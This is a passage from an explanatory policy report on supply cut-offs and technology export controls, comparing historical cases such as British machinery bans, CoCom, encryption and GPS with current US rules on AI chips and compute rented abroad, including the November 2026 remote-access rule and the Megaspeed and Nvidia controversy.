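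### Stockpiles, subsidies, allies and screening

The main ways governments can make a supply cut-off less harmful include friend-shoring, which means moving supply to politically allied countries, and investment screening, which means reviewing and sometimes blocking foreign purchases of domestic companies.

| Policy | Main cost | Speed | Risk reduced | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Buying and storing the goods | Months | A short interruption | A long embargo |
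| Subsidy for home production | Public money, perhaps for decades | Up to a decade or more | A cut-off by any foreign state | Loss of funding, or failure of a single plant |
| Friend-shoring | Dearer supplies, public loans | Years | A cut-off by a rival | A cut-off by an ally |
| Investment screening | Lost foreign capital | Immediate | Loss of capacity that still exists | Dependence that already exists |

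Stockpiles work only if governments or firms build them in time. When the 2025 restrictions began, some manufacturers held about a week's worth of magnets. Buying during a shortage also pushes prices up further. The United States has since added $2 billion to its defence stockpile. Metals keep well in storage, but a reserve of AI chips would need constant replacement because newer models outclass old ones within a few years.

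Subsidies deal with a longer embargo but take much longer to work. CSIS counts over $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare-earth production. The Defense Department bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs a mine in California, and guaranteed the company $110 per kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price were $70, the government would pay the other $40, or $40 million for every 1,000 tonnes. The guarantee puts politics ahead of cost, since it exists to keep a mine open at prices that would otherwise ruin it. In 2025 domestic production met a third of American consumption, and most of the imports still came from China.

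Funding also has to be sustained, because rebuilding a supply chain can take a decade or more and today's Congress cannot bind a later one, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A Pentagon rule that bars Chinese rare-earth magnets from weapons takes effect on 1 January 2027, but defence contractors are lobbying for delays because no Western source can meet their needs. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China on rare earths within ten months. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* projects that most new projects in the United States and allied countries will reach scale only around 2035, which is far more plausible than Trump's timeline given how long earlier efforts took.

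The Australian company Lynas is an example of how screening can help and how slow friend-shoring is. In 2009 a Chinese state-owned company tried to buy a majority of Lynas, but withdrew when Australian regulators insisted that it take less than half. Lynas still needed capital, and after China's 2010 restrictions a Japanese government agency provided $250 million. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, at a plant in Malaysia. Australia blocked the sale within months and at little cost, but Lynas took well over a decade to become an alternative supplier.

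Small gains of this kind can substantially reduce the cost of a cut-off. New plants in Malaysia and the United States helped lower China's share of refining from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025. For a buyer with the same mix of suppliers and an elasticity of 2, the formula above shows that this change reduces the rise in cost after a complete Chinese cut-off from 216 percent to 158 percent.

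Allied governments have signed many agreements to speed this up. In December 2025 the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea launched Pax Silica, a declaration covering the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. In November 2026 the Quad countries (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) announced several critical-mineral deals in Manila. The second Trump administration has signed more than 40 mineral agreements, but most are not legally binding. In its trade agreement with Washington, Malaysia made a more specific promise not to impose bans or quotas on rare-earth exports to the United States.

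Uneven Chinese supply makes such coalitions harder to hold together. After the Busan truce, the European Union received its largest magnet shipments in four years, and Evenett warns that the EU could lose this treatment if it restricts imports from China. A European carmaker with plenty of Chinese magnets has little reason to pay extra for Australian metal, even though the new mines need such customers to survive.

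## What earlier technology controls achieved

Governments have tried to keep technology from rivals for more than three centuries. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists British statutes on textile equipment from 1695 onwards, and later ones on the tools of metalworkers, potters and glass-makers. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first major American restrictions on dual-use goods to the First World War, ninety years before a 2007 rule on military uses in China. So the policy reading of the claim about politics was often true long before AI. It is harder to say when such rules changed where the technology ended up.

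An export control can succeed in three ways. It can deny the target a usable version of a technology for as long as the technology matters, delay the target's access to it, or force the target to spend more money or engineering time to get the same thing. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* quotes a 1958 definition by the economist Thomas Schelling that requires the other country's loss of military strength to justify the harm to the country imposing the control.

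Delay is the hardest of these to measure, because observers see only the gap between leader and follower:

$$\text{gap} = \text{delay from controls} + \text{lag without controls}$$

If a country is eight years behind the leader and would have been six years behind under free trade, the controls have added two years to its lag. Most of the debate about Cold War controls is over how much of the lag they caused.

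### Britain's machines and artisans

To keep its lead in mechanised industry, above all in textiles, Britain banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while France had about 900, according to estimates in Juhász (2015), *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*.

The ban on emigration failed first. The French government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine-builders, and a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain, some of whom later moved to other French firms. Garmon reports that Henry Wansey, an English cloth manufacturer who toured the United States in 1794, found a factory where Americans had built the machines on site from British models. By 1824 a parliamentary committee had concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible"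 to stop determined artisans from leaving, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

Britain kept its ban on exporting many machines until 1843, although customs officers had trouble telling forbidden machines from permitted ones. In an 1825 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Joseph Hume said that France charged a 35 percent duty on legally exported English machinery, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled out of Britain.

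The law also had a gap, because Britain restricted exports of spinning machines but freely exported "tools", which included the planing machines and lathes used to make them. In an 1841 debate recorded in Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, the MP Emerson Tennent compared this to giving foreigners the tree while refusing them the fruit. By then France, Belgium, Switzerland, Prussia and several other countries had their own machine-building industries. That June, a committee recommended repeal, according to The Spectator.

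Smuggling still added to the cost of machinery. British machine-makers put the average premium for smuggling out the machinery of a whole cotton mill at 25 percent, while Tennent put it at 50 to 75 percent. The machine-makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had a reason to make smuggling sound easy. But even a high premium adds little to the price of the final product. If machinery made up a fifth of the cost of yarn, a 25 percent premium would raise that cost by 5 percent. At the start of the Napoleonic blockade in 1806, French machine-spun yarn sold for at least double the British price, so most of the French disadvantage must have had other causes.

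Juhász argues that the bans slowed France down, because blueprints and a few engineers could not replace the practical skill of a large British workforce.

In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) suspects that Britain's ban was too porous to matter much. He notes that New England's mills faced the same ban and were arguably more advanced than Britain's, which is a good reason to think that local conditions mattered more than British law.

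### A blockade that built an industry

From 1806 Napoleon tried to close continental Europe to British goods, including yarn that Britain was eager to sell. This was an import ban rather than an export control, but it shows what can happen to a backward industry when a stronger competitor's products stop arriving.

The blockade affected some parts of France more than others. British goods could no longer reach northern France by the short sea crossing, so smugglers brought them in through Germany or southern Europe. Juhász used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French region before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. By this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increases in the north and small ones in the south. She then compared the growth of cotton spinning across regions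 with different levels of protection.

Spinning capacity grew much more in the protected regions, and the advantage lasted. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The published version, Juhász (2018), also found higher industrial output per person in these regions up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

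Comparing regions within France can't show how far the country as a whole caught up. France kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the war, and Pseudoerasmus notes that decades later French spinning still looked backward compared with Britain's. But French cotton exports grew faster than British ones after 1815, which suggests that some of the new firms could compete abroad. In a 2017 article for the American Economic Association, Juhász warns against using her result to justify protection today, since multinationals now move technology and people much more easily.

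The French spinners could also get machines, legally or illegally. A ban on a finished product gives the target's own producers a protected market, but a ban on production equipment makes it harder for them to supply that market. The American controls of 2022 restricted both advanced chips and the machines that make them, so whether China repeats the French experience depends heavily on the equipment controls.

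### CoCom and the Soviet gap

From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to preserve their military lead. The Bucy report, an influential 1976 Pentagon study, accepted that the Soviet Union might eventually catch up and recommended guarding a short list of critical technologies to keep the West some years ahead.

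CoCom's members never signed a binding treaty, and their interests differed. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States sold a smaller amount of advanced technology to the Soviet Union than West Germany, France or Japan did. Soviet agencies also stole technology and bought it through front companies. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the Soviet collection programme met more than 3,500 requests from industry between 1976 and 1980, and that about 70 percent of the items it acquired in the West were under export control. By 1990 most successful acquisitions came through third countries, by resale or legal purchase. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, were making personal computers that neither CoCom nor the United States controlled unless they contained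 restricted American parts.

The most notorious breach was an illegal sale to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s by companies in two member countries. Japan's Toshiba Machine supplied several milling machines that could cut metal along nine axes, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied their electronic controls. Japanese paperwork described the machines as an older model that export controls didn't cover. Soviet shipyards used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines and warships harder for the United States to track. Merton puts the sale at $17 million and rightly distrusts the $30 billion estimate of the damage, which rests largely on a claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. Even so, a few machines were enough to defeat the control, because each could make propellers for years.

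Despite such breaches, the Soviet Union stayed behind. In 1990, the National Academies estimated that it lagged by 5 to 10 years or more in most key technologies. American agencies rated the United States ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies that year, up from 13 in 1986. By 1983, however, the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies, according to an intelligence estimate from that year in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

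Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom "worked", though they also call its results mixed. Cappiello, in *Minding the Gap*, argues that policies on both sides, including Western controls, widened the technology gap between East and West and hastened the collapse of communism. Most of the evidence, however, attributes the Soviet lag to Soviet failings. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* attributes it to quarrels between ministries, poor maintenance and official fear that computers would loosen control over information. Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind and judged controls only "possibly" a factor. Even years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

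Levin and colleagues note that the gap persisted when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and when it tightened them about ten years later. If controls had been the main cause, the gap should have narrowed in the 1970s. This evidence is only suggestive, since the relaxation was partial and a new factory takes years to affect an industry. On the available evidence, CoCom imposed real burdens and probably caused some delay in fields where the Soviet Union needed many machines and a steady supply of parts, but nobody has shown how long that delay was.

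### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all.

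The mathematics of encryption was already public, and programmers outside the United States could write the same software. Copies of strong encryption programs also spread over the internet. A 1996 National Academies study, quoted by Liu and colleagues, warned that the controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition". American software companies were losing sales and pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

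Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the controls failed, and they clearly did fail to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. They may have delayed its use in ordinary products by a few years, because companies sold one weak version everywhere instead of maintaining a separate foreign product. Some of the harm reached the United States much later. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

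### Satellites and navigation signals

Congress tightened controls on commercial satellites in a defence act for 1999, to stop satellite technology from reaching China. European manufacturers did not face the same rules, and one of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, built satellites without restricted American parts so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

According to Merton, the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and later recovered to about 50 percent. The first figure predates the law by several years, so the law can't account for the whole fall. But the control gave buyers a reason to avoid American parts, and there is little sign that it held China back. By Schelling's definition, it looks like the worst trade-off of the American cases.

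The United States let civilians use its Global Positioning System (GPS) but deliberately degraded their signal, leaving errors of up to about 100 metres, while its own forces used an accurate one. Users got around this by placing a receiver at a precisely known location, where it could calculate the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby.

Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove other states to build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its older system, GLONASS. Fear of an American cut-off was probably the main motive for China and Russia. It was one of several motives for Europe, which also expected Galileo to bring orders for its industry.

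Replacing GPS took even rich states a long time. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020. The United States therefore kept much of its leverage for well over a decade after its rivals and allies had decided to stop depending on GPS.

### Nuclear materials

Nuclear controls have come closest to denying other countries a technology, although secrecy about the science failed quickly. The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

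Controls on materials have lasted better. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce, or highly enriched uranium, which takes an enrichment plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian facilities, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by agreeing on common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

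Export controls did not stop Pakistan from building a bomb, with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Export controls are only part of the reason. Countries such as Japan and Germany could have built weapons but chose not to, partly because the United States promised to defend them.

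### Five properties compared

| Case | Physical or copyable | Suppliers | Allies' agreement | Target's capacity to replace | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery and artisans | Physical, but easy to copy from a model | One at first, several by 1841 | None | High with British workers | Unknown, probably small |
| CoCom | Mostly physical | Several, with more outside CoCom by the 1980s | Broad but not binding | Low | Unknown; the whole gap was 5 to 10 years |
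| Encryption | Copyable | Many | Weak | High | A few years at most |
| US satellites | Physical | Few | Europe did not follow | High, through European suppliers | Little sign of any |
| GPS | A broadcast service | Mainly one | Not needed | High but slow | Well over a decade |
| Nuclear materials | Physical, with copyable designs | Few | Broad, with treaties | Low in most states | Decades in some states |

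Time gained is the result that the other four properties help to explain. Six famous cases are too few to show how much each property matters, but some patterns stand out. Easy copying ruined the controls on encryption. Bomb designs could also be copied, but this did not ruin nuclear controls, because a builder still needed material that was hard to make. The success of controls depends on whether some necessary part of the technology remains physical and scarce.

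The number of suppliers can also change while a control is in force. Britain was at first almost the only source of modern spinning machinery, but it later competed with machine-makers it had helped to equip. Agreement among allies matters most when several of them can supply the same thing, as with satellites, and matters little when one country runs the whole service, as with GPS, although allies may then start building their own.

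### Chips, rented compute, closed models and open weights

| | AI chips | Rented compute | Closed models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Physical | A service on physical chips | A service, with copyable answers | Copyable |
| Suppliers | Very few at key stages | Many data centres, few sources of chips | A few leading developers | Anyone with a copy |
| Allies' agreement | Essential | Needed from host countries | Hardly needed | Nearly useless after release |
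| Target's capacity to replace | Low for the best equipment | Limited by its own chips | Growing | No need to replace |
| Time gained | Possibly years | Until the target has enough chips of its own | Until a rival model catches up | None after release |
| Closest precedent | CoCom | GPS | GPS | Encryption |

China is a much stronger target for chip controls than the Soviet Union was for CoCom. Galeev and Sastry note that China sells technology worldwide, recruits engineers from companies such as ASML and TSMC, and can retaliate by restricting rare earths. CoCom also existed before transistors transformed electronics, whereas Washington has had to assemble its coalition with the competition already under way. But smuggling undermines chip controls less than it did CoCom's. A few milling machines met the Soviet need for quiet propellers, while a developer of leading AI models needs tens of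 thousands of chips and has to replace them within a few years. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival short of compute even if some chips are steadily smuggled in, so they can realistically aim to delay the rival's progress but not to deny it the technology.

Rented compute resembles GPS because the provider can switch it off, although a data centre operator can cut off a single customer, while GPS satellites broadcast to everyone. A GPS receiver is useless once the signal stops, but a company that loses access to rented chips keeps any model it has already trained on them, so a late cut-off achieves much less than an early one.

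A closed model is also a service that its supplier can withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast CoCom, which restricted machines and blueprints, with the American order of June 2026, which restricted access to a running model. They expect such orders to push even allies into building alternatives, as Europe built Galileo as an alternative to GPS. Fewer may succeed than that precedent suggests, because a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a state that wants to stay near the frontier of AI has to keep paying for new models. However, distillation makes closed models easier to imitate than GPS was. Withholding access can hurt the target quickly, but any delay it causes lasts only until the target has a good enough substitute.

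Open weights spread as freely as encryption software did, but encryption software ran on any home computer and stayed useful for many years. Newer models soon overtake the largest open models, which also need expensive chips to run. Without those chips they are of limited use, like a bomb design without the material to build the bomb. Chip controls can therefore still limit how many copies of these models a rival runs, but they help little against a small model that is already dangerous and runs on ordinary hardware.

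## Controls on AI chips and on computing power rented abroad

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the restrictions as a way to limit exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, but they applied to civilian buyers too. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the Chinese armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so controls on military buyers alone would not have worked.

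### From limits on chips to limits on countries

The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to Capacity's *Nvidia CEO*, Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip, for the Chinese market, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop the model that made it famous. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on the speed of connections between chips and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

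In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits around total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is $989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832$. Multiplying by the number of bits makes different chips comparable, because a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

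BIS also began to require a licence to sell the chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Otherwise a Chinese company could have bought them through a foreign subsidiary.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in its last days in January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were almost completely shut out. Every other country got a quota, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 leading chips. A country could double its quota by making commitments to the US government.

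The middle tier included friendly states such as Poland and Switzerland. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration had no replacement ready.

The new administration first tightened the limits on sales to China itself, then loosened them. In 2025 it effectively stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had developed to keep selling there, by requiring a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to reverse it. In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200,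 a much stronger chip with the same TPP as the H100.

Since January 2026 BIS has considered such sales case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is also under a set limit. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, is just below the TPP limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 at 36,000, exceed it. BIS's *News and Updates* lists three conditions: the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

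### Renting what China could not buy

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American chips as their data centres took on Chinese customers.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026. But rented chips tend to sit in large clusters, so ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train leading models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

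These figures are rough. In April ChinaTalk put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. The share depends on how many chips China makes and how many are smuggled in, and outsiders can't reliably count either.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released its interim rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Under its central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

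Dividing the limit by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

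This limit is low. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training leading models, so the rule also covers many data centres that only run models for users. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice this limit each year without a licence.

The limit applies to the capacity that Chinese and other covered companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company stays below the limit. Companies can't avoid it by splitting work between sites that operate as one system, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to those companies would together exceed the limit. Chinese companies would have to spread ChinaTalk's estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents over nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres to stay below it,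 and the chips would then be useless for training a large model.

A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight note that a supplier may need a licence when, for example, the data centre serves a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

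These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this binds operators who had no part in importing the chips, including American companies with data centres abroad. Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence.

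A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. About 45 countries, including these five, now face such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese companies. Israeli designers may face disruption too, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers can qualify for the easier route.

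There are several exceptions:

- Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month.
- The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own terms. BIS presumes that it will approve most sales there, and buyers on an approved list need no licence.
- Data centres can rent any amount of compute to Chinese companies for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see. The supplier must report the arrangement, and The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that systems with generative models don't qualify.
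- Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's tiers and quotas. It keeps an older provision that applies American export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, most of the controls would not cover chips from Taiwan.

The combined terms for a company headquartered in China are now as follows:

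| Route to advanced chips | American terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Import H200-class chips into China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Import Blackwell chips into China | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Install its own chips in another country | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP in another country | Case-by-case review, except for recommender systems |
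| Rent less than that in another country | Usually no licence |
| Rent in the United States | Not covered by the November rule |

### A disputed reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also says that much of this renting was already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence for chips supplied "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says that this always included chips in a foreign data centre if such a company used more than half of the computing capacity, and it has told violators to come forward. For example, if a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, those 600 chips total only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but on BIS's reading the supplier has needed a licence since 2023.

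Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deployments "contestable", with good reason. BIS had earlier treated rented computing capacity, like remote software, as outside its rules, and had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS would not have sought a power it already had. BIS's position is stronger when it refuses a licence for new chips, because its authority over exported hardware is well established.

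### Megaspeed, Nvidia and enforcement

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, but no court or agency has published a finding against the company. Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules.

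A second allegation is that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that American officials had concluded she was, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry denies. According to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*, investigators in Singapore found too little evidence to prosecute her for espionage but warned her about inaccurate company disclosures. The US Attorney General said in November that his department had reached no conclusions about her.

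Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after admitting an affair with her. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump intervened. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports Trump's statement that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. When Huang resigned, Observer noted that nobody had accused him or Nvidia of diverting chips. Nvidia's internal review of its compliance with export controls and several congressional investigations are continuing, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

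Neither the scandal nor the evidence from Chinese models establishes how many chips reached China illegally. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that several Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. But they could have rented those chips in another country, which most of the industry considered legal until November.

The allegations raise doubts about enforcement. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and two others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and accused the Commerce Department of obstructing the move. BIS expects the new rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, and ChinaTalk reports that the agency's processing times have already risen steeply.

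BIS has punished large companies, but slowly. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chipmaking machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. A fine of that size doesn't deter much unless BIS catches a good share of offenders. If a seller earns a 50 percent profit margin and has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine equals the profit. Criminal charges and the loss of export privileges also deter sellers.

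### What location, user and use checks can establish

To prove diversion, an investigator has to find out where a chip is. An inspector can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the sales records, but this shows only that the chips were there on that day. Chips can also report their location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the round trip limits the distance:

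$$\text{distance} \le 150 \text{ km} \times \text{round-trip time in milliseconds}$$

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. The method works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another device.

A location check would not have revealed the renting that the November rule restricts, because the chips were where their owners said they were. Detecting it requires a check on users. A data centre's operator knows who signs its contracts and pays its bills, and can ask for ownership records. This information can establish that a customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. It is weaker evidence that an apparently independent customer isn't working for one, which is why the rule covers who controls a customer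 and who the customer's own customers are.

Use is the hardest of the three to verify. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange, and can often tell from this when the customer is training a very large model. It is harder to tell a recommender system from a language model without looking at the customer's programs and data, which customers have good reasons to keep private.

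The exception for recommender systems therefore depends largely on what companies report about themselves, and it may cover a lot of computing. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne runs the two largest data centres with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor and earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes the customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which both recommends videos and develops AI models.

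Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so a few inspectors could cover most of it. But Epoch can track only the sites it knows about, and companies that want to hide their Chinese customers will probably use others.

### Withholding chips or selling dependence

Supporters of tighter controls argue that compute is scarce and that each chip China gets helps it catch up. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly argues that H200 sales help China build better models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise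 get.

Opponents of the controls want Chinese developers to depend on American chips. Huang called the controls a "failure" in May 2025 and argued that they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. On this view, each Nvidia chip sold in China takes a customer away from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, made a similar argument when he said that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

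Huang has a commercial interest in this argument. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8 percent, in the quarter to July 2026. Their share was once about 26 percent, though it would have fallen anyway because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew so quickly.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far American sales can slow Chinese chipmaking. Beijing was subsidising domestic chips well before 2022, and it has good reason to keep doing so regardless of what Washington allows, because a supplier that sells to China now could still cut it off later. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips, although most other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software. This suggests that dependence on Nvidia lasts for some time even under export controls, which weakens the case that Washington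 must sell more chips to preserve it.

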